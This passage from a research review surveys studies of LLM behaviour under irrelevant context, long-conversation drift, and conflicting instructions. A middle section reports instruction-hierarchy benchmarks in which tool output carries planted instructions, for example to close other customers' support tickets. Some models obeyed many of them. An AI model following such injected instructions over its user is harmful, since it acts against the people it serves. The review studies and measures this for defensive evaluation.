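The kind of text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0%, almost the same as with Shakespeare. The amount of text mattered more. On an easier set of problems, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by about half.

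Reasoning also usually got shorter when the problem followed an unrelated one in the same conversation or shared a message with another problem. The largest cut was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash answered graduate-level science questions in the second turn. Its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%, so shorter reasoning isn't always worse. In repeated runs on 30 of the olympiad problems, the loss was mainly on the medium and hard ones.

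The reasoning that the models cut was mostly checking. On the easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens when it saw the problem alone and after 698 when a passage of Shakespeare came before it. Its reasoning after that point shrank by 36% with the Shakespeare added.

To test whether the added text itself made the model stop reasoning sooner, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the context. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

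Rodionov and colleagues used the same method to study stated confidence. They interrupted Qwen3-32B's reasoning shortly before the end and had it rate how likely its answer was to be correct. When given the same reasoning from a problem seen alone, the model chose its highest rating 62.0% of the time with nothing added and 90.4% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front. On a numerical scale, the shift was smaller, from 85.9% to 90.4%. They ran this test on only one model and did not check which ratings were more accurate. Still, a developer who has checked a model's confidence on short prompts can't assume that the same rating indicates the same chance of being correct on long ones.

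Shorter reasoning explains only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had produced with Shakespeare text in its context and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. Its score rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the Shakespeare text before the model checked, the score reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it got on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching only 69.3% with the Shakespeare text removed, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone. Extra checking evidently works less well when the context contains irrelevant text.

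Asking in the prompt for more effort didn't solve the problem either. It made gpt-oss-120b's reasoning slightly longer, but the model still wrote about half as much after the Shakespeare text as it did without it.

The clearest evidence that reasoning length doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy comes from fine-tuning. Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of the small model Olmo 3 on examples that included irrelevant text. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the fine-tuned model still wrote 2,606 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,869 when it was given only the problem. But its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.8%, about as much as the original model's drop from 94.5% to 89.1%.

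These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that models reasoned for longer as distractors became more similar to the question. But a model can dismiss a passage of Shakespeare in a sentence, while it has to examine a document that seems relevant to the question. So reasoning length alone is a poor sign of whether a context has harmed a model's performance.

### Which explanation fits which case

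When a model has to look up a fact, the content of the added text affects accuracy more than its length. Even very small models remain accurate with tens of thousands of tokens of neutral filler, while a few misleading passages lower accuracy sharply. Recent models may tolerate much more filler. *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over real-world graphs, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a change that was not statistically significant but is too large to dismiss. The kind of filler had no clear effect on either model. However, the shortest context was already 200,000 tokens, so the test would not detect a loss of accuracy that occurs in the first few thousand.

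There is good evidence that even plainly irrelevant text lowers accuracy on hard reasoning problems. The Shakespeare experiment supports this better than the masking experiment does, because its added text was ordinary and visible and the problem came right at the end. Some of the loss occurs because models check their work less, but the rest has no settled explanation. The position of the relevant text matters for some models and hardly at all for others, so a tester has to measure its effect for each model. If shortening an input removes information needed for the answer, the test is flawed. A tester should check for this first whenever a model does worse on a shortened input.

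A better experiment would vary these causes separately on the same reasoning problems. It would start at a few hundred tokens, to detect early drops in accuracy, and continue to the limit of a current model's context window. At each length, one version would add ordinary unrelated prose and another would add related passages that mislead without contradicting the evidence. Both would place the problem at the start, middle and end equally often. If accuracy fell with unrelated prose at every position, that would be evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. Any further fall with misleading passages at the same length would measure the effect of distraction. The tester could then have the model reason for as long as it did when given the problem alone. If accuracy recovered, shorter reasoning was the cause.

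## Does behaviour drift over a long conversation?

Drift is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the conversation so far, while the user's goal stays the same. Unlike a fixed document, a conversation grows to include the model's own replies. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so the model may repeat an early mistake or take a change of tone further.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, searched 150 real conversations for errors that models carried over from their earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old code, which caused a bug in the new code. A judge model flagged such errors in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%).

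Huang and colleagues tested whether length caused the errors by taking 96 of these cases, replacing all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and having GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new replies. This result largely follows from the design, since a model can't carry over code that is no longer in its context. Rerunning the original conversations would have shown how many of the errors recur and how many were due to chance. Many conversations also offer little opportunity for drift, because the model could answer 36.4% of the users' messages without seeing anything earlier.

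### How to measure drift

The simplest measure is to ask the model the same probe question before and during a conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with models playing people who seek advice, asking about their concerns, emotions and motivations. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, E, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(answer before the conversation), E(answer at turn t))

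The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so identical answers give a drift of zero. But some changes are appropriate. For example, a client whose adviser has just reassured him should describe his emotions differently.

Luo and Laban also varied how they presented the conversation to the client model. All three models they tested drifted less when every message was labelled as the client's own or its partner's than when they were given a standard transcript. So a drift score can depend on how the software presents the history, even when the words are the same.

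Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compare the tested model with a reference model that keeps to the goal. Both models receive the conversation so far, and each gives a probability to every token that could come next:

divergence at turn t = sum over tokens of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is the reference model's. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "therefore" and "so". If the reference model gives them 90% and 10% and the tested model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.51. The reference model in the study was GPT-4.1, which also saw the user's original goal. Two models differ in style from the first turn, so only a change in divergence during the conversation is evidence of drift.

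A third measure uses the model's internal activations. In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer questions as themselves and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They defined a direction in the activations:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the ordinary assistant − average activations while playing roles

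A reply's position is the projection of its activations onto this direction. A lower value means the model is less like its usual assistant character.

Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. The tested models stayed near their usual position when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

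The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position. Much of the movement may therefore come from user messages becoming more emotional or philosophical as the conversation goes on. Sending a late message in a fresh conversation would show how much the history adds.

The position is also only a rough guide to harm. When Lu and colleagues asked a harmful question after a role-playing turn, the position in that turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

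### Steady decay or an equilibrium?

Dongre and colleagues argue that a model's divergence from its goal fluctuates around a stable level over a long conversation, which they call an equilibrium, and that reminders of the goal can reduce the divergence. This differs from the common view that divergence keeps growing as the model loses information and its errors compound.

The tests for drift used two settings. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with these rules, such as to add a personal anecdote. The second was τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested models played the customers, each with a fixed goal.

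In τ-bench, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered average divergence by 6–12%, depending on the model. A judge model's average rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

To estimate the equilibrium in the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence, D, from each turn to the next:

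D at turn t+1 − D at turn t = a + b × (D at turn t) + noise

equilibrium = −a / b

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has moved too far. However, b would also be negative if nothing carried over between turns. Suppose each turn's divergence is a fixed average, m, plus independent noise. An unusually high value will then usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted line will have a = m and b = −1. Three of the six published values of b are within 0.05 of −1.

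The most extreme value, −2.44 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, implies that the divergence would never settle at an equilibrium, because each deviation would be 44% larger than the last and in the opposite direction. Reminders also didn't always help in this task. They lowered the estimated equilibrium for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7.

The study is reasonable evidence against rapid, runaway decay, but eight turns are too few to distinguish a stable level from a slow trend. A stable level can also be a bad one, since a model can move far from where it started and then stay there. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. The debates started out similar, but each model's replies moved towards a region specific to that model, and the end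 points were comparable when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates.

Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence than these repeats. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points. Ko and Geiping treat any score above one as a sign of separate regions, but the score can never fall below one, and two identical groups would score two.

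### Tasks split across several turns

The best-known evidence that conversations harm performance comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split the instructions for tasks with known answers into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives at most one further fact per turn.

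Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the instructions over several messages lowered the average score by 39%. When the same pieces came in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the pieces. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
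|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it received the pieces of a task over several messages, with all of them repeated in the last, than when it received them in one message. The last message contained everything it needed, so the earlier conversation had evidently done harm. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on the wrong answer. They explain in the 2026 version of their paper that the true loss may be larger than the measured one, because a model gets credit for its best attempt when the task is split across messages.

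"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" ran every task ten times and measured aptitude, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting a task's instructions across several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The two measures can exaggerate this contrast on tasks scored only as right or wrong. A model that goes from ten correct runs to six keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

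The loss also looks more like a sudden drop than gradual drift. In a smaller experiment with 31 tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as the instructions came in two pieces, and using as many as eight made little further difference.

Newer models still lose accuracy, though somewhat less. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a 33% loss, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found drops of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. These are absolute drops, so they can't be compared directly with the 33%.

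Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated gradual disclosure from other things that happen in conversations. The user might also correct a detail or switch from a related task to the one that counts. These are GPT-5.5's scores on 200 school mathematics problems, with each kind of change occurring twice:

| Conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0% |
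| User reveals details gradually | 96.0% |
| User corrects details | 97.0% |
| User switches task | 87.5% |
| All three | 80.5% |

Gradual disclosure lowered GPT-5.5's score by only three points here, but on 100 difficult web-search questions it lowered the score from 65% to 46%. Task switches seem to cause errors partly because the model loses track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request, it was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, but 82% of the time after two task switches.

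Training can reduce the loss in performance when a task is split across turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own single-turn behaviour removes most of this loss. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory, and these models also did better when they later received the full history.

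### Separating drift from ordinary variation

A model may answer the same question differently simply because its output is partly random. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, used three conditions to separate this variation from drift in a model's stated confidence:

- Single question: the model answers once, with no earlier conversation.
- Conversation: the model answers, then receives four neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate.
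- Fresh repeats: the model answers the same question five times, each time in a new context.

The fresh repeats share no history, so any difference between the first and fifth is ordinary variation. Drift is the change within the conversation beyond this variation. The table gives the change in confidence between the first and fifth answers, in percentage points, averaged across 15 questions per model.

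| Model | Conversation | Fresh repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Only Claude's change in confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three models. Almost all of the change came from five open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points. No model's confidence changed on factual questions.

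The study probably also has a scoring fault, which makes its claims about calibration unreliable. Harshavardhan reports that Gemini's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.327 on the first fresh repeat to 0.005 on the second, and calls this natural improvement. But the model had no memory of the first repeat, so it couldn't have learned from it. The design is still worth copying with many more questions.

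### What would demonstrate drift

To test for drift convincingly, a tester would keep the goal fixed and ask the same probe question at several points in a conversation. They would put each probe in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it didn't influence later turns, and use fresh repeats to measure ordinary variation. Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length would show whether those replies caused any change in the answers. To support a claim of steady decay, the change would also have to grow with the number of turns.

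Li and colleagues come closest to showing that a model's own replies hurt its later performance. They replayed the user's messages from 2,973 split-task conversations but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, with a 22.3-point gain on function-calling tasks and a 13.3-point drop on programming tasks, where the earlier replies were evidently useful. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was almost the same whether the replacement text was short (6.9 points) or about as long as the original replies (6.8).

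These gains compare a new run with an old one, so they include some ordinary variation between runs. For 40 conversations with the small model Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues therefore also regenerated the final answer with the history unchanged. Final answers scored 35.8 points higher with neutral replies in the history than in this rerun. This is good evidence that Qwen3-14B's own replies had lowered its scores, but these were conversations that had gone badly, so the average effect is probably much smaller.

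When Li and colleagues replaced only one reply at a time, the reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely correlated with the effect (−0.005). A bad early reply could do as much damage as a recent one, which doesn't suggest that harm builds up steadily.

The experiments by Laban and colleagues also meet the standard for showing that conversation itself does harm, because performance dropped little when models got the same information in one message. Lu and colleagues have good evidence that models move away from their usual character in some conversations, but they haven't separated the effect of earlier messages from that of the latest one. None of these studies shows steady decay while the goal stays fixed, but they don't rule it out, because most of their conversations had 20 turns or fewer and a single chat can run to hundreds.

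## What should a model do when its context contradicts itself?

Suppose a lease sets the notice period at 60 days in one clause and 90 in another, and a tenant asks a model how much notice she must give. The lease supports two answers, so a tester has to decide what a good reply would be before scoring any replies. The model could follow the higher-ranked source, follow the most recent statement, choose one answer but report the conflict, ask for clarification before answering, or give both answers.

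When conflicting instructions come from sources with different authority, it makes sense for the model to follow the source with more authority. An instruction hierarchy usually ranks the system message above the user and the user above tool output, as Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model breaks this rule if it follows a hidden instruction on a web page over the user's instructions, because the page is tool output. When one person changes their mind, it is better to follow their most recent statement. Tack and colleagues scored their conversations this way, so if a user corrected a detail, they counted the corrected version as right.

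Neither rule helps when the conflicting parts have equal standing and arrive together. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model should then explain the conflict and ask, because this leaves the decision to the user. But an agent working overnight has nobody to ask. For reports based on several documents, *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) favours acknowledging both sides. The most useful reply to the tenant would probably give both figures and advise 90 days' notice, which satisfies either clause.

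The choice of rule can greatly change a score. Suppose a system message requires replies in English, a later user message asks for French, and a tester runs the conversation 100 times. The model answers in English without comment 60 times, answers in French without comment 25 times, answers in English and explains the English requirement 5 times, and asks which language to use 10 times.

| What counts as a pass | Score |
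|---|---|
| Answering in English (higher rank) | 65% |
| Answering in French (latest line) | 25% |
| Mentioning the conflict | 15% |
| Asking first | 10% |

All four scores describe the same 100 replies. The first score rises to 75% if a question written in English also counts as following the rule.

### Obeying the higher-ranked source

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, is the largest recent test of the hierarchy. It contains 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 involve a conflict. In 499 of these, the user asks for something the system message forbids. For example, the system message might ban the word "example", and the user might either ask the model to say it or innocently request "a couple of examples". In the other 1,824, the user sets a harmless task, such as summarising some emails, and the tool output contains an instruction the user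 never gave, such as to reply in another language.

A reply passes if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. It doesn't have to complete the task, so a refusal can pass when the requirement is a prohibition. Code alone checks most replies, and 1,103 scenarios also use a model as judge. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on all 300 replies that McCauley and colleagues checked.

They group the scenarios by the kind of requirement at stake, such as format, accuracy or permission to use a tool, and give each kind equal weight. The two sorts of conflict also count equally:

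overall compliance = (compliance when user contradicts system + compliance when tool output contradicts user) / 2

Without this weighting, the tool scenarios would dominate the score because there are more of them. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each, and overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The table shows the average and the results for five of the configurations.

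| Model | User contradicts system | Tool output contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium effort) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the system message almost equally well, but Grok followed far more of the instructions in tool output. A developer whose product reads web pages therefore can't rely on a test of conflicts between system and user messages.

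The remaining 365 scenarios are controls without a conflict. In 299, the system message still contains its rule, but the user's request is compatible with it. In the other 66, the tool output contains no planted instruction. Models passed 96.6% of the first kind and 98.3% of the second, so they could nearly always do the work when nothing contradicted their instructions. The controls also expose a model that refuses everything, even though it would pass many of the scenarios that test prohibitions.

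Subtracting the conflict scores from the control scores does not give a paired drop, because the controls use different requests and measure whether the model did the task, while the conflict scenarios measure whether it kept to the requirement. To see whether models were passing by refusing to work, McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 passing replies from the tool scenarios. The model had fully completed the user's task in 79% of them and substantially completed it in another 17%.

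Resistance varied widely between requirements, which the average doesn't show. Models resisted 94.0% of the time when the tool output contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of the time when the instruction was to answer in a different language. Closing a stranger's ticket is worse than answering in the wrong language, but the average weights the two equally, so overall compliance is a poor measure of danger.

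Compliance scores can depend heavily on what counts as a pass. On 99 shared scenarios, average compliance with the system message rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, then fell to 85.0% when the message also prescribed a particular refusal. DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass the last version, a reply had to follow the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so DeepSeek may have broken the original rule no more often than before.

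A fixed ranking also has exceptions. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system message that tells the assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, which is a tool. Following the checker's verdict over the user's request respects the hierarchy, because the checker's authority comes from the system message. A purported verdict in a document has no such authority.

### Respect for rank or a habit about position?

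In IH-Benchmark's conflicts, the higher-ranked instruction comes first. The system message precedes the user's request, and the user's request precedes the tool output. This is how chats normally work, but it means that a model could get a perfect score by always following the first instruction it reads. To detect such a habit, a tester also has to put the higher-ranked instruction last:

| What the model does | Compliance with the system rule placed first | Compliance with the system rule placed last |
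|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the higher rank | 100% | 100% |
| Always follows the first line | 100% | 0% |
| Always follows the last line | 0% | 100% |

An ordinary hierarchy test measures only the middle column, where the first two models look identical. The third appears to disregard the system message, although rank does not affect its behavior in either direction.

In October 2026, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these explanations with a benchmark called WhoWins. In one of its scenarios, the model has to write some data about accounts, and five sources each require a different style for the names of the fields. For a field that holds the account's owner, the styles would look like this:

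| Source | Required style | Field name |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy, in the system message | camelCase | accountOwner |
| Repository configuration, also in the system message | PascalCase | AccountOwner |
| User message | kebab-case | account-owner |
| Tool result | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_OWNER |
| Saved note from an earlier session | snake_case | account_owner |

A field name can follow only one of these styles, and a short program can detect which one the model used. In one trial, Qwen3-8B called the configuration tool again and used the capitals it specified. That result alone can't explain why the model followed the tool over the operator, because the tool's line differed from the operator's in its position in the context, its role (the type of message that carried it) and its label (the words that introduced it, such as "Operator policy for this deployment").

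Laddha and colleagues therefore keep the wording of each instruction fixed and change how it reaches the model. Each source asks for each style equally often, so a model's tendency to use camelCase can't skew the results toward the operator. They swap the order of the lines, put two lines in one message or in separate messages, and send the operator's policy either in the real system message or in a user message with the same label. The 1,080 scenarios also include conflicts over which tool to call, where to save a file, how to order three steps and whether to refuse an action.

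They tested 14 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, which gave 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and almost 1.9 million replies. Most results are shares of "decided" replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first prevailed in 72 to 95% of decided replies, depending on the model. When the same lines were in separate messages, the first prevailed in only 23 to 63%. Splitting a message in two could therefore reverse which line usually prevailed, even though the words and their order stayed the same.

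The families also differed in how they treated the operator. The middle column of the next table shows how often models followed the later line when a user message, a tool result and a saved note conflicted, with both orders tested. The last column shows how often they followed the operator's line when it came first.

| Family | Later line wins, no operator involved | Operator's line wins when sent first |
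|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

The middle column suggests that the Qwen models prefer later lines, whoever sent them, and that this preference accounts for much of what would look like disobedience to the system message on a hierarchy test. The gpt-oss models had almost no such preference and usually followed the operator, which fits with OpenAI having trained them to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages.

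The best evidence that gpt-oss gives weight to the role itself comes from trials that put the operator's policy last. gpt-oss followed the policy about 88% of the time when it was in a real developer message, which is where gpt-oss receives operator policy, and 54 to 63% of the time when the same words were labelled text in a user message. Position can't explain the difference, because the policy came last in both cases. Position still had some effect, since moving the developer message from first to last made gpt-oss follow it more often, by 12 to 20 percentage points. The same move produced a rise of 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 followed the policy more than half the time in only three of ten combinations. A model that simply followed the last line would have followed the policy far more often, so Qwen 3 doesn't exactly fit any row of the simple table.

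When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the operator's policy came first, all 26 combinations followed the policy less often in the system message than as labelled user text, by 6 to 49 points. The system role may cause this drop, but so may the tool descriptions, which these models' chat formats also place in the system or developer message, next to the policy. None of the 26 combinations showed the drop on formatting tasks, which involve no such tools. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a developer who builds an agent on these models should still test where to put a policy.

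Leaving out undecided replies can overstate how well a model follows the operator, since taking no action is also a failure when the operator's policy says where to save a file. The smaller gpt-oss model followed the operator in 63% of decided replies but only 35% of all usable ones, because it often took no action.

These models hardly ever reported the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies to two-way conflicts for phrases that flag a conflict or hedge, and found them in at most 2.92% of decided replies for any combination. A keyword search will miss some wordings, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion. Most users would get an answer without being told that the model had dropped an instruction.

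The results cover only open-weight models, and most of the instructions are a single line. In 50 scenarios with realistic surrounding text, gpt-oss followed the operator's line 15 to 30 points less often than it did without that text. Leading closed models may behave quite differently, and a test that never changes the order of instructions can't show how that order affects them.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

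A model might fail to mention a conflict because it didn't detect it. A study by He and colleagues tested this by asking models about conflicts directly, then checking how they responded when not asked. The study started with 100 writing tasks, such as an email to a software developer, and added requirements for content, wording, length, format and style. It then appended requirements that clashed with existing ones, so that the email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators removed clashes that were open to interpretation, such as a requirement to write 150 to 200 words paired with one to be "brief".

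When He and colleagues asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. These scores are good, but the models still raised quite a few false alarms. Sonnet's scores across the types of conflict imply that it found nearly every conflict but also flagged about 26 of the 100 instructions that had none.

Models seldom used this ability when they simply received the instructions. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o produced the text without comment 97.5% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 told the user about the conflict most often, but in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a resolution itself in 9%. Some models acknowledged conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so 32% of the time with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six.

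When the prompt told GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them, it asked in 96% of the conflicting cases, up from 1%, but it also asked needless questions about 40% of the instructions that had no conflict. If one instruction in twenty contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask roughly 48 useful questions and 380 needless ones per 1,000 instructions. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked needless questions about only 22% of the instructions without a conflict, but it also asked about fewer of the real conflicts (84%). The rate at which a model asks about real conflicts is therefore hard to interpret without its rate of needless questions.

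ConInstruct and WhoWins also found opposite effects of position. ConInstruct placed each new requirement either before or after the one it contradicted, within a single instruction, and models were more likely to satisfy the later one. In WhoWins, the first line in a message usually won. The two studies used different models, and ConInstruct's requirements sit in a paragraph of other demands, while most of those in WhoWins are bare one-line rules. ConInstruct also relied on GPT-4o to judge which requirement a reply had met, and GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in 90% of the cases checked. Probably no rule about position holds for all models and layouts.

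### Documents that disagree about the facts

With contradictory facts, there is often no instruction to obey, and the first question is whether the model sees the problem. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, built a test for this by planting contradictions in news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages:

1. GPT-4 picks several statements from a document and writes a contradiction of each, together with a rephrased version.
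2. A program inserts the contradiction somewhere else in the document or replaces the original statement with it.
3. The program discards versions that read unnaturally, using a language model's estimate of how surprising the text is.
4. Two people check that the finished document really contradicts itself, and label the kind of contradiction.

In an article about kidney donors, for instance, one sentence puts every donor's age between 20 and 45, and the planted sentence describes a 70-year-old donor. The set has 449 contradictory documents and 442 consistent ones. Without the consistent ones, a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks.

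A correct "yes" can still be a lucky guess or refer to something harmless. Li and colleagues therefore also ask for the evidence:

evidence hit rate = documents where the model picks out the planted sentence / documents with a planted contradiction

GPT-4 did best of the four models tested and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable. The models found contradictions about facts more easily than those about a character's feelings or opinions. These models are now very old, and the longest documents have only about 2,200 tokens.

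Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, point out that a model could get a 100% hit rate by returning every sentence. They add evidence precision, the share of returned sentences that are real evidence. The contradictory documents average 38 sentences with one planted sentence each, so returning everything would give a precision of less than 3%.

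False alarms become a serious problem in real collections of rules. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models whole policy documents with planted contradictions and asked them to report every contradiction. The models found more than 90% of the planted ones, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real.

Many false alarms come from defining contradiction too loosely. Sami and colleagues count two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A generous leave policy for professors and a stricter one for temporary staff don't contradict each other, because nobody is subject to both. The two clauses in the lease might not contradict each other either. If 60 and 90 days are both minimum periods, a tenant who gives 90 days' notice complies with both, although a question about "the notice period" still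 has two answers.

To apply this definition, a model needs the text around each clause, because exceptions tend to be there. When GPT-5.1 judged pairs of clauses from a local government's policies without the surrounding text, it found 81 of 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five neighbouring clauses on each side, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. The precision is somewhat overstated, because the false alarm count leaves out alarms that match a planted clause with the wrong partner.

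The method also found five contradictions that already existed in published policies. Two policies at the University of South Florida require people to report discrimination on forms with different names. Neither policy clearly outranks the other, so a model should mention both forms, since confidently naming one could send somebody to the wrong place.

### Scoring an answer drawn from mixed evidence

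Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore tries to measure whether an answer admits that its sources disagree. A model first splits the answer into separate claims. It then compares each claim with each document and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

conflict count = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document / all claims

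conflict ratio = average over claims of (contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents))

Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. The claim that everyone should get vaccinated has two documents on each side, so it counts as a conflict with a ratio of 0.5. The claim that most people should get vaccinated, but some people with allergies should not, has a ratio of zero, because all four documents support at least part of it and partial support counts as support. In an example from the paper, four of an answer's six claims have evidence on both sides, giving a count of 0.67, and the average ratio is 0.38. The same answer would get a perfect score on an older measure that needs only one supporting document per claim.

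The two scores can differ greatly for a false claim. A claim that every document contradicts has a ratio of 1, the worst possible, but adds nothing to the conflict count because no document supports it. The count is therefore useful only alongside the ratio or an ordinary accuracy check.

The labelling step works well. On 2,293 claims with known evidence, Gemini 3.5 Flash distinguished conflicting from non-conflicting evidence with an F1 score of 0.939. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

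They then had three models each write 100 short reports from conflicting documents. About half of the claims in the reports had evidence on both sides. Asking for balance barely helped. GPT-5.4-Mini's conflict count was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 with brief advice to hedge and 0.502 with detailed rules. Qwen3-32B's count fell from 0.539 with the plain prompt to 0.520 with the brief advice, but rose to 0.558 with the detailed rules.

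The metric may partly explain the small effect. The detailed rules required the models to attribute information to its sources. A sentence such as "The first study found a benefit, but the second found none" gives both sides, yet the program may split it into two claims, each contradicted by a document. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If they are right, the metric penalises some of the replies it was meant to reward, and a tester would need to keep such sentences whole.

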